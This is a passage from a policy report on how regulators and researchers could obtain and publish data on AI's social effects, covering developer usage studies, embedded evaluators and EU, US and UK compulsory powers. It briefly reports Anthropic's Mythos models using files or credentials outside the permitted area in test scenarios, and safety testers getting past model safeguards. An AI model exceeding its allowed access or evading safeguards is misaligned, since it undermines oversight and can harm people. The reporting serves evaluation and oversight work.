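The model also sorted conversations by how people worked with Claude. It classified a conversation as automation if the user handed over a task with few further instructions or only passed back error messages, and as augmentation if the user refined a draft with Claude, asked it to explain something or had it check finished work. In the first edition, 57 percent of conversations were classified as augmentation and 43 percent as automation. Anthropic publishes the underlying totals, so the Stanford team could compare its payroll results with them.

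The first edition covered only people who used Claude through its own website and apps. In September 2025, Anthropic added businesses that connect Claude directly to their software. 77 percent of their use looked like automation, compared with about half on the website. Anyone who used the first edition as a guide to AI in the economy would have underestimated automation. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting the omission, but an outsider could not have done so.

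Other omissions are harder to repair. The classifier can't distinguish a professional programmer from a teenager building a game, so it may record a hobby as work. It also can't detect whether the user's employer kept the result. The Index covers only Claude, whose users include many programmers. People who use AI mainly for recipes or companionship may choose another product.

OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues (2025), gives a very different picture. Automated classifiers sorted about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53 percent of the total in June 2024 to 73 percent a year later, and programming accounted for only about 4 percent. The researchers also matched about 130,000 users to occupation data inside a secure system that released results only for groups of at least 100 people. This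 showed that a developer can link usage to jobs without exposing individuals, which a monitor would need in order to study hiring.

But the study left out business accounts and users who said they were under 18, so it can't show how companies or teenagers use ChatGPT. These are two of the groups a monitor would most want to know about.

Three months after OpenAI published that study, Wired reported a dispute inside the team that produced it. In *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* (2025), Maxwell Zeff wrote that Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the study, had told colleagues in a parting message that the team faced a tension between rigorous analysis and serving as the company's advocate. Four unnamed people said OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms. OpenAI rejected that account and said its economists did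 rigorous work that covered disruption as well as benefits. Cunningham's complaint is stronger than the anonymous claims because he is named, but no outsider has seen a list of unpublished papers that could be used to check either side's account.

Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, with people supervising, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models rated the tasks. A model may overrate the kind of work it produces, and nobody outside the company can re-rate the tasks.

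Other measures from the same company give different impressions. In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and the test scores suggested that progress had only about doubled. Anthropic's staff also told METR that AI still mainly assisted with research rather than doing it fully autonomously. These measures describe different things, so all could be accurate, but a company that published only one could make AI's role look enormous or modest.

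METR also disagreed with part of Anthropic's interpretation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Without outside access to the private version of the risk report, readers would have had only Anthropic's interpretation.

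### What outsiders find missing

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclosed about their main AI models. Companies received one point for each of 100 indicators on which they had published the information. Some companies supplied reports for the index, and the researchers assembled the rest from public documents. The average score was just under 41. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people used the models and with what effect.

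The fall in the average score from 58 in 2024 to 41 isn't a clean measure of growing secrecy, because the researchers had changed both the indicators and the set of companies. Four of the 13 companies were new to the index and scored between 14 and 32, while the other nine averaged about 49. Still, the low scores on usage and impact, which matter most to a social monitor, don't depend on any comparison with 2024.

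*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh, Chim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 186 reports that developers had issued with new models and 183 evaluations published after release, most of them by outsiders. It scored each from 0 to 3 for the detail it gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the treatment of the workers who label data. The developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and they had become less detailed over time on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more thoroughly.

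The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers, because a paper about bias will naturally give details about bias, while a launch report has to cover everything. Outsiders also could not replace developers on every subject, since only a developer can say with authority where its training data came from or what it paid for moderation. Developers' employees said in interviews that such disclosures got low priority unless they helped to sell the product or a regulation required them.

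That last finding is some of the best evidence for compulsory reporting. However, none of the seven subjects was AI's effect on jobs in other industries, so a developer could have scored full marks without publishing anything about whether its customers were hiring fewer people.

### Evaluators with desks inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Such evaluators could deal with the problem of the six missing countries, because they might learn which results the company left out by reading internal documents and talking to staff.

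Anthropic moved first, announcing on 18 September that a business owned by the consultancy Accenture would test its models and safeguards. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is also an evaluator. The redacted eleven-week study came from a separate, earlier arrangement, but embedded evaluators' reports could be redacted too.

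OpenAI's start was more troubled. In October it fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report, quotes Balesni as saying that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators learn much less from interviews if staff think a frank answer could get them fired.

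On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four organisations credible partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI said the agreements met its commitments under the White House accord it had signed in September, but did not mention Altman's pledge.

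So far the companies have announced evaluators of model behaviour, safeguards and dangerous knowledge, but no labour economist or psychologist with the same access to usage records. Adding one would cost little compared with the $1 billion that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest in evaluation over five years. An economist inside Anthropic could check, for instance, whether people agree with Claude about which conversations count as automation. But the company could still end the post after an unwelcome report unless the contract protected it.

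### Evidence that would settle the dispute

An embedded evaluator could list every study of social effects that a developer completed in a year and count how many favourable and unfavourable ones the company published. If it published 24 of 30 favourable studies but only 2 of 10 unfavourable ones, the count would confirm the critics' main worry that the public record is badly skewed. If it published about four-fifths of both kinds, that worry would look much weaker, at least for that company. The evaluator would need to publish only the counts, so commercial secrecy would be a poor excuse for redacting them.

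European incident reports could provide a second test. Developers must report serious incidents to the European Commission, while the Hiroshima reports to the OECD are voluntary. The Commission could compare what the same company disclosed in each over the same period, to see whether companies disclose more incidents when reporting is mandatory or only describe the same ones more briefly and cautiously.

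Comparing Anthropic's models provides little evidence about whether pre-release testing by Britain's AI Security Institute makes them safer. In a weakened test environment that Anthropic built, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the permitted area in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. The institute had received Mythos 5 and tested Mythos 5.2 before release, but had not tested Mythos 5.1. Anthropic changed too much between versions for anyone to attribute the improvement to the institute. A better test would take many models, some of which the institute had examined before release, and compare the flaws that users and outside researchers found in them after release.

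Finding out whether companies stop sharing data when the news is bad takes time more than access. A developer could promise to publish the same ten usage figures every quarter for three years, with definitions and dates fixed in advance. The ten should include some that could embarrass it, such as the share of users who show signs of emotional dependence. If the figures kept appearing on schedule after several bad quarters, there would be more reason to trust voluntary data than there is now. If the company dropped or redefined the embarrassing ones, legislators would know which figures to require first.

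## Legal powers to compel data from AI developers

A compulsory power is a legal power to require information or access, backed by a penalty. The European Union, the United States and Britain have several that apply to AI developers, but legislators wrote almost all of them for purposes other than monitoring AI's effects on society, such as checking that a model is safe, policing competition or compiling economic statistics. An official who wants to know how chatbots are affecting junior lawyers has to work out whether one of these purposes covers the question and whether the law lets anyone publish the answer.

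### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can request technical documents, test models, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can also restrict access to a model, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

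Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may ask a provider for the documents that the Act requires it to keep and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. If the answers aren't enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary, or appoint independent experts to do so. A provider that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or refuses access risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

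The Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, separate from the UN panel, that can prompt the Commission to use these powers. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the Union. Under Article 91(3), it can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider if the experts need the information for their own tasks and the request is proportionate, but the Commission may refuse.

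Those tasks mostly concern systemic risks and ways of testing for them. An expert who wanted figures on junior hiring would have to present falling employment as a systemic risk of the model. That argument has some basis, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to "society as a whole". But the Commission's list of large-scale harms for providers of the most advanced models to address covers weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, and does not include employment.

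The AI Office sent its first requests in August 2026, and lawyers describe them differently. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* calls them legally binding and dates them 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them 24 August and gives their title as "Simple request for information". The later date is probably when the requests were announced, since 29 August was a Saturday and the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, posted about them on LinkedIn that weekend.

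According to Mondaq, the AI Office can send simple requests for information about certain AI products. A company may ignore such a request, but it risks a fine if it gives a misleading reply. Article 91 doesn't distinguish between simple and binding requests for providers of general-purpose models. It requires them to supply what the Commission asks for, and Article 101 sets penalties for those that don't. The August requests were therefore probably binding despite their title.

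In one set of requests, the Commission asked about safety, security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor their models after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes the subjects as cybersecurity, safety and copyright. None of these accounts mentions a question about work or mental health. The Commission might get some usage data from the question about monitoring, but the Act would then require it to protect any trade secrets in that data.

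### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a right to data from the largest online services. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission brought ChatGPT under these rules by designating it a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function has about 159.1 million, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

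Under Article 40(4), a researcher applies to a national regulator. The regulator checks that she belongs to a research organisation, has no commercial interest in the result, discloses her funding and can keep the data secure. She must also promise to publish her results free of charge, which is unusual because most powers to compel data protect secrecy much more carefully than publication. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the company a formal request for the data. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't hold the data or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets.

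The research must help people understand systemic risks in the EU or judge the company's response to them. The Act lists harm to minors, elections, public health and mental well-being among these risks. A psychologist studying emotional dependence on ChatGPT would therefore have a strong case for access to data, but a labour economist would have a weak one.

Even the psychologist may struggle to get data, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine and people who confide in it are usually not searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the decision does not seem to separate the product's functions. They compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. But OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", which they think may include the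 chat function. If regulators disagree, researchers could find out which newspapers ChatGPT cites but not how often lonely people talk to it for hours.

Article 40(12) gives a wider group of researchers, including those at nonprofits, access to a service's public data. This right is useful for studying social networks, where people post in public, but less useful for studying ChatGPT, where most conversations are private.

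Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, has already used vetted access under the law to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 6 percent of its global revenue. But the designation covers only one chatbot, ChatGPT, and the Commission can revoke it if ChatGPT stays below 45 million users for a year. A small companion app would not come under the rules, even if its users were very dependent on it.

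### American statistical and investigative powers

The Census Bureau's main survey of AI use is voluntary, but the Bureau could make a survey compulsory. Title 13 of the United States Code, which governs the Bureau, already requires businesses to answer the Annual Business Survey and the economic census, which takes place every five years. For a new compulsory survey, the Bureau would normally have to publish its reasons in the Federal Register and get the White House budget office to approve the questions.

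Title 13 allows fines of up to $500 for a business that refuses to answer and up to $10,000 for one that deliberately gives a false answer, though general sentencing law may allow somewhat more. Either fine would be negligible for a large developer. The Census Bureau, in turn, may not publish anything that identifies a business.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a broader power under section 6(b) of its founding act, which lets it order most companies to file reports or answer written questions about their business, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it used section 6(b) to ask OpenAI, Anthropic and three large technology companies about their partnerships. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they measured and monitored the effects of companion chatbots on children, which is close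 to what a monitor of social effects would ask.

The FTC may publish what it learns, apart from trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and it usually does so in a staff report that combines the companies' answers. This process can be slow; the Commission sent orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. A company that refuses to answer faces a daily penalty, which the statute set at $100 and later adjustments raised to several hundred dollars, and a court can also order it to comply. The FTC also brings cases against companies for deceiving consumers, so their lawyers will read each question as the possible start of a case.

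The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. The Commerce Department uses section 705 of the act to survey suppliers of goods such as microchips, and wilfully refusing to respond is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the act to require developers of very large models to report on their training, security and safety test results. In September 2024 the department proposed collecting these reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the proposal became a rule.

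Biden's order lasted less than 15 months. Section 705 is also temporary, because Congress has to keep renewing it, and companies' answers under it are confidential by default. A president could use it to get a quick look at the industry, but it would be a poor basis for a public data series.

### State laws and a bill on job losses

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of the largest models must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and much faster if someone is in immediate danger. The largest companies must also send the office summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

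New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator that will publish annual reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states define incidents narrowly, around deaths, serious injuries and dangerous failures of control, so incident reports would not cover effects such as translators losing work.

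A narrow Illinois law comes closer to social monitoring. Since 2022, employers that rely only on AI analysis of video interviews to decide who gets an in-person interview have had to report the race and ethnicity of the applicants they accepted and rejected. A state department analyses the reports every year and tells the governor and legislature whether the data show racial bias. But the duty falls on employers, not developers, and an employer can avoid it by having a person look briefly at the videos. The law also sets no specific penalty for failing to report.

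In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a judge or Congress could override these laws, so a national data series that relies on the reports they require would be at risk.

At the federal level, Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many posts they decided not to fill. The department would publish the results.

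The question about posts left unfilled because of AI is the most valuable part, because economists cannot recover those decisions later. But employers would have to say which decisions were due to AI, and they have reasons to exaggerate or deny its role. New York added a similar question to its mass-layoff notices in March 2025, a checkbox for job cuts caused by automation, and no employer was reported to have ticked it in the first months. Employers' answers would be more useful if the Labor Department could compare them with payroll records and with developers' figures on what those employers had bought from them.

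### British powers, old and proposed

Many compulsory business surveys in Britain are still run under the Statistics of Trade Act 1947. The Act lets the Office for National Statistics (ONS) require businesses to report on matters such as staff, costs, output and services, so that officials can follow economic trends. A business that doesn't reply can be fined up to £2,500. The ONS may not publish figures that identify a business without its written consent.

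Parliament added a second power in 2017 by amending the law that governs the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees the ONS. The Authority can now require larger companies to hand over information they already hold that it needs for official statistics. For example, a supermarket might have to supply its till records instead of filling in a form about prices. A company that refuses without a reasonable excuse commits an offence and can be fined. This is probably the closest existing British power to what a monitor would need, since it covers companies' records as well as their answers to survey questions.

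On 19 October 2026, the government sought a different power by tabling an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendment is meant to help officials find out how cybersecurity incidents involving AI happen, with consultation and detailed regulations to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

Two opinion articles disagree about how far the Bill's powers extend. Miller, whose own firm has caught its AI agents misbehaving, writes in *Cyber security* that the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, while reporting near misses would stay voluntary. When an MP asked the minister for an example of an incident the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign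 AI firms*, reads the powers much more broadly, arguing that a developer anywhere in the world could come under the Bill as a critical supplier if, say, a British energy company used its model. Ministers could then, she argues, inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions.

Miller's reading seems the safer guide to the information power because he quotes the condition that triggers it, though later regulations will settle much of the argument. Even on Smith's reading, the clause's purpose is cybersecurity, so it would help a monitor count serious failures by AI agents but not study AI's effects on hiring or loneliness.

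Some peers wanted further measures, according to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*. Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, and Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience, which the government has resisted. The government also rejected a power to shut down dangerous AI systems in an emergency (Mondaq, 2026).

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, calls for a much larger change. The MPs on the committee found ten gaps in British safeguards, including no legal power to access models, no mandatory incident reporting and no independent checks on developers' safety claims.

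The MPs want an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to SCL, it would make developers of high-risk models justify their safety claims, give independent evaluators meaningful access and report near misses as well as incidents. A change in a model's capabilities or use would trigger a new assessment. A new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, could pause training, delay a release or suspend a service. The committee also wants legal protection for whistleblowers, after former employees described contracts and financial pressures that discourage people from speaking up.

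The most useful proposals for a monitor of social effects are mandatory incident reports and an agreed definition of unacceptable harm, which is needed to count harms consistently. The ten gaps do not include the lack of figures on how people use AI or how it affects their jobs. The committee could still address this, because it describes the report as the first in a long inquiry that also covers adoption.

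### The powers compared

| Power | Who holds it | What it reaches | Purpose | What may be published | Cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 90–92 and 101 | European Commission | Documents, information and access to general-purpose models | Compliance and systemic risk | Findings, without trade secrets | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | National regulators, on behalf of researchers | Data from designated services, including ChatGPT from January 2027 | Research on systemic risk | Research results, which researchers must publish | Up to 6% of turnover |
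| US Title 13 | Census Bureau | Answers from businesses | Statistics only | Totals that identify no business | $500 on the statute's own scale |
| US FTC Act, section 6(b) | FTC | Reports and written answers from most companies | Studies, policy and law enforcement | Findings, without confidential commercial information | A daily sum, and possibly a court order |
| US Defense Production Act, section 705 | President, through the Commerce Department | Reports and records from industry | National defence | Little, by default | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison |
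| California frontier AI act | Office of Emergency Services | Serious incidents and summaries of risk assessments | Catastrophic risk | Anonymised yearly summary | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Office in the state's financial regulator | Safety incidents and safety plans | Severe harm | Annual reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois video interview law | State commerce department | Race and ethnicity of applicants screened only by AI | Detecting bias | Yearly finding for governor and legislature | No specific penalty |
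| US job impacts bill, introduced 2025 | Labor Department | Employers' layoffs, hires and unfilled posts due to AI | Public information | Quarterly results | None unless enacted |
| UK Statistics of Trade Act 1947 | ONS | Returns from businesses | Economic statistics | Totals that identify no business, unless it consents | Up to £2,500 |
| UK 2017 amendments | UK Statistics Authority | Records that larger companies already hold | Official statistics | Totals that identify no business | Criminal fine |
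| UK cyber bill clause, October 2026 | Ministers | Information on incidents involving AI agents, perhaps more | Cybersecurity | Depends on later regulations | Depends on later regulations |

The powers with the heaviest penalties have the purposes least suited to monitoring AI's effects on society. The European Commission could fine a developer hundreds of millions of euros for hiding a safety document, while the fine for ignoring a statistical agency could be less than the weekly cost of employing one engineer.

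### Could anyone get monthly usage by occupation?

Suppose a monitor wants monthly data on how much lawyers, nurses, programmers and other occupational groups use each developer's products. Economists could combine this with payroll data to study actual use of AI instead of relying on which jobs are exposed to it.

No developer keeps a table of AI use by occupation ready to hand over. Anthropic can classify requests by task, but a request for help with a contract may come from a lawyer or from her client. OpenAI matched a sample of its users to their occupations for one study. A monitor would therefore need the power to make a company compile new figures, because a power to collect existing documents might yield nothing.

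The FTC could probably compel AI developers to provide this data. An order under section 6(b) of the FTC Act can require a company to file periodic reports on its business, and the FTC does not have to allege wrongdoing to issue one. The Commission could then publish combined results. But it would have to remain interested in the data for years, and its staff are used to producing one-off studies.

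The Census Bureau and the ONS have the right purpose, and both could survey developers about their customers' occupations, but this would stretch laws meant for collecting information about a business's own activities. The ONS might use the power it gained in 2017 to demand usage records and classify them itself, but a government office would then hold millions of people's conversations. The European equivalent is a 2024 amendment to EU statistical law, which lets statistical offices require data from private companies when the data are strictly necessary for official statistics. The amendment is better suited to this question than the AI Act or the Digital Services Act.

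If the Commission used the AI Act to ask how many nurses use Claude, it would have to explain how the answer would help it judge whether Anthropic is complying. It can reasonably ask how many people use a model, since the Act treats a model's reach as one sign of systemic risk, but a request for users' occupations is harder to justify. A researcher requesting data under the Digital Services Act would have a similar problem, and a successful application would produce a study rather than a monthly series.

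The state laws and the British cyber clause would not cover the data, because they concern incidents or, in Illinois, job applicants. A president might claim that the Defense Production Act covered it, if the occupations mattered to the armed forces. The job impacts bill would yield useful figures from employers but none from developers.

Even after a statistical office obtains the data, it may be unable to publish a total, because with so few developers a total can reveal one company's figures to its rivals. Suppose that in March lawyers send 70 million requests to one company, 20 million to a second and 10 million to a third, and the office publishes only the total, 100 million. The second company can subtract its own 20 million and learn that its two rivals received 80 million between them. The market leader's figure can be no higher than that, and the limit is only 14 percent above the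 true number. If the second company knows that the third is small, it can make a closer estimate. Statistical offices routinely withhold totals that reveal this much.

The monitor could publish an index that starts at 100 and shows only growth, or combine lawyers with accountants and architects. Either would protect the companies better but be less useful to a law school deciding how many students to admit. The companies could also consent to publication, but the monitor would then depend on their goodwill again. So it would probably need a law that specifically allows it to publish the total for lawyers, even if rivals can infer something from it.

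### Should the body that measures also enforce?

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights proposes a single independent body, established by law, that would monitor AI's harms, write codes of practice and impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The committee's chair wants the body to have "the teeth to ensure enforcement" (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*).

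The main advantage of letting a monitoring body suspend products is that companies answer its data requests promptly, and it can act the same week it spots a growing harm. In June 2026, a member of the House of Lords complained that the AI Security Institute had found ways around the safeguards of two Anthropic models before release, including ways to extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released a model regardless. According to Hansard, the peer wanted the institute itself to have the power to delay or prevent a launch.

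The objection that people are less frank with someone who can punish them has some support in American history. Around 1960 the FTC was investigating a paper company, St. Regis, and demanded the company's copies of forms it had sent to the Census Bureau. The company refused because the Bureau had promised confidentiality. In 1961 the Supreme Court sided with the FTC, reasoning that the promise covered only the Bureau's copies. Congress changed the law the next year to protect companies' copies too, evidently because it thought businesses would otherwise stop giving the Bureau honest answers.

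Aviation offers a closer comparison. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration invited pilots to report their own mistakes and near misses, but soon found that they were reluctant to report themselves to the agency that issued their licences. In 1976 it handed the reports to NASA, which has no power over pilots. NASA still runs the scheme and removes pilots' names from the reports.

Frankness matters less for usage figures, though. A computer records the number of requests from lawyers, for example, so a company could distort that count only by falsifying a record or choosing a convenient definition. An audit could catch either. But a safety engineer deciding whether to mention a near miss is in the same position as the pilot. The argument for separation is therefore strong for voluntary reports and interviews, but only moderate for usage figures.

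Separating the agency that collects data from the one that enforces rules also does little good if both can read the same records. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics runs a compulsory, confidential survey of workplace injuries, while a different agency inspects workplaces and issues fines. But employers answer the survey from injury logs that inspectors can also demand to see, and researchers have repeatedly found that the survey misses many injuries.

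The US Environmental Protection Agency has successfully combined enforcement with publication. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release each year. The agency can fine factories that don't report, and it publishes the figures for each factory by name, so residents can look up a nearby plant. If it had promised the companies statistical confidentiality, it could not have published figures for a town with only one factory. AI has few leading developers, so a monitor that follows the census model too strictly could collect excellent data that it can't publish.

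I still think the two jobs should go to different bodies, mainly because enforcement can distort the choice of indicators. A regulator that has approved a product has a reason to define emotional dependence narrowly, since a high figure would suggest that it had made a mistake. A regulator that is building a case has a reason to define it broadly. A company under investigation will contest the definitions in court, so the data series could stop for years while judges decide what counts as a companion chatbot.

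The measuring body should still be able to punish a company for not answering. People who oppose giving a monitor "enforcement powers" often confuse this with punishing the company for what its answers reveal. The ONS can already fine a business for ignoring its survey without being considered a business regulator, but its £2,500 fine is too small to matter to an AI developer. A monitor needs to be able to impose a larger fine, but only for refusing to answer or answering falsely. It also needs a rule that a company's answers can't be used as evidence against it on any other charge.

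Keeping the monitor separate from the regulator can slow enforcement and duplicate requests for data. Suppose the monitor reports that the share of chatbot users with signs of emotional dependence has doubled across four companies. The regulator then has to use its own powers to find out which company is responsible, and the companies will complain that they are answering the same questions twice. A delay of a few weeks is tolerable for an effect that develops over months, but not for an AI agent operating on the internet outside human control. Reports of dangerous incidents should therefore go straight to the regulator under a separate legal duty.

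The Commons committee's proposal divides the work differently. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the AI Security Institute would provide technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. The institute would not have to punish companies, and voters would know whom to blame. But the arrangement would do little to encourage companies to be frank, because they would know that the institute's findings could be used to suspend their products. That trade-off is probably right for safety tests, though usage statistics would be better held by a statistical office that is legally separated from enforcement.

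### Trade secrets, privacy and foreign companies

Developers have a legitimate reason to keep some data secret. Monthly figures on usage by occupation would show rivals which customers a company was winning and roughly how much computing power it needed. This information quickly loses most of its value to rivals, so publishing it three or four months late would remove much of the harm, and economists studying hiring could easily wait. But the company should not decide for itself what to withhold, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's study.

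Privacy is a better reason for caution, because people tell chatbots things they would not tell a census taker. A monitor does not need copies of these conversations, and if it had them, the police and the security services would eventually ask for them. It could write the classification method, have the developer run it on its own computers, and receive only totals for groups of a minimum size, much as in OpenAI's study of occupations. To check the results, a few of the monitor's staff could classify a random sample of conversations inside the developer's secure system and compare their answers with the software's.

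Foreign jurisdiction is the hardest problem for Britain. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes that British law does not reach the firms behind most frontier models. A company with a London office can be fined there, but its records may be in California, and its home government may object, as the White House reportedly did over British testing in September 2026. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* attributes that objection to President Trump.

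A company could also withhold its products from a country that compels it to report data. Smith cites research finding that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU, which she attributes to regulatory friction. The gap between the two figures fits that explanation, but filing a quarterly table is a far lighter duty than proving a model safe, and few companies would give up British customers to avoid it. The duty would be easier to defend if it were a condition of selling in the country and covered only use there, which would exclude data on American users. The EU can demand more because its market is larger.

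No law can give a monitor usage records for open models that people run on their own machines, so the monitor has to estimate this use from surveys.

### The minimum terms of a monitoring power

A short law could give an existing statistical office what it needs. At a minimum, it would have to settle the following points.

1. **Purpose and subjects.** The law should name the measurement of AI's social effects as a purpose in itself and list the main subjects, such as use by occupation and age, and signs of emotional dependence. The office could add an indicator after public consultation.
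2. **Who must report.** The threshold should be the number of users in the country, set low enough to include popular companion apps. A company that falls below it should keep reporting for three years, so that a shrinking service doesn't vanish from the data just as its users are leaving for another.
3. **Calculated figures.** The office must be able to require a company to compute a figure by a method the office has published, and to inspect how the company did it. A right to existing documents is not enough.
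4. **Publication.** The law should list the totals that the office will publish on fixed dates, even if rivals could infer something from them. A company could ask for a delay, but an independent official would decide within a month, and the office would announce that it was withholding a figure and for how long.
5. **Limits on use.** Conversations stay with the developer. No regulator, tax office or police force may obtain the returns, including the company's own copies.
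6. **Penalties.** Fines for refusal or deliberate falsehood should rise daily and depend on turnover. A cap of 1 percent would be well below the AI Act's and still worth €200 million for the company with a turnover of €20 billion.
7. **Changes.** A developer that alters a product or a classifier in a way that affects the figures must warn the office beforehand and supply both versions for at least two quarters.

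## Who pays, and how companies and donors can influence findings

A law can require developers to answer a monitor's questions without settling who pays the monitor. Whoever pays may influence what the monitor studies, how it measures things, and when it publishes. Suppose a chatbot company gives a university $2 million to study AI and mental health. If the money is for research on how chatbots help anxious people, the researchers may never study dependence. If they do, they may count people as dependent only if they use a chatbot for four hours a day, when a two-hour threshold would be just as defensible and would give a much higher figure. If the contract gives the company 60 days to comment on a draft, the report may come out just after the company's next product goes on sale.

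### Six ways to pay for a monitor

Every source of money can cause some version of these problems.

| Source of money | Possible effect on subjects | Possible effect on measurement | Possible effect on timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public appropriation | Ministers and legislators favour some subjects | A cut shrinks the sample or removes a question | A budget dispute interrupts releases, as the 2025 US shutdown did |
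| Membership dues | Large members block awkward subjects | Staff use definitions that every member accepts | Results wait for a committee |
| Voluntary government gifts | Work follows the donor's priorities | Countries that pay get better coverage | Staff hurry to finish for a summit the donor is hosting |
| Philanthropy | Work follows the risks a foundation already worries about | Researchers adopt measures the foundation likes | Results appear when a grant is up for renewal |
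| Commercial clients | Questions without a paying customer go unanswered | Categories suit the client's products | Clients see results first, and the public may never see them |
| Levy on developers | Payers lobby to narrow the list of subjects in the law | Payers lobby over definitions | Lawsuits over the levy hold up the work |

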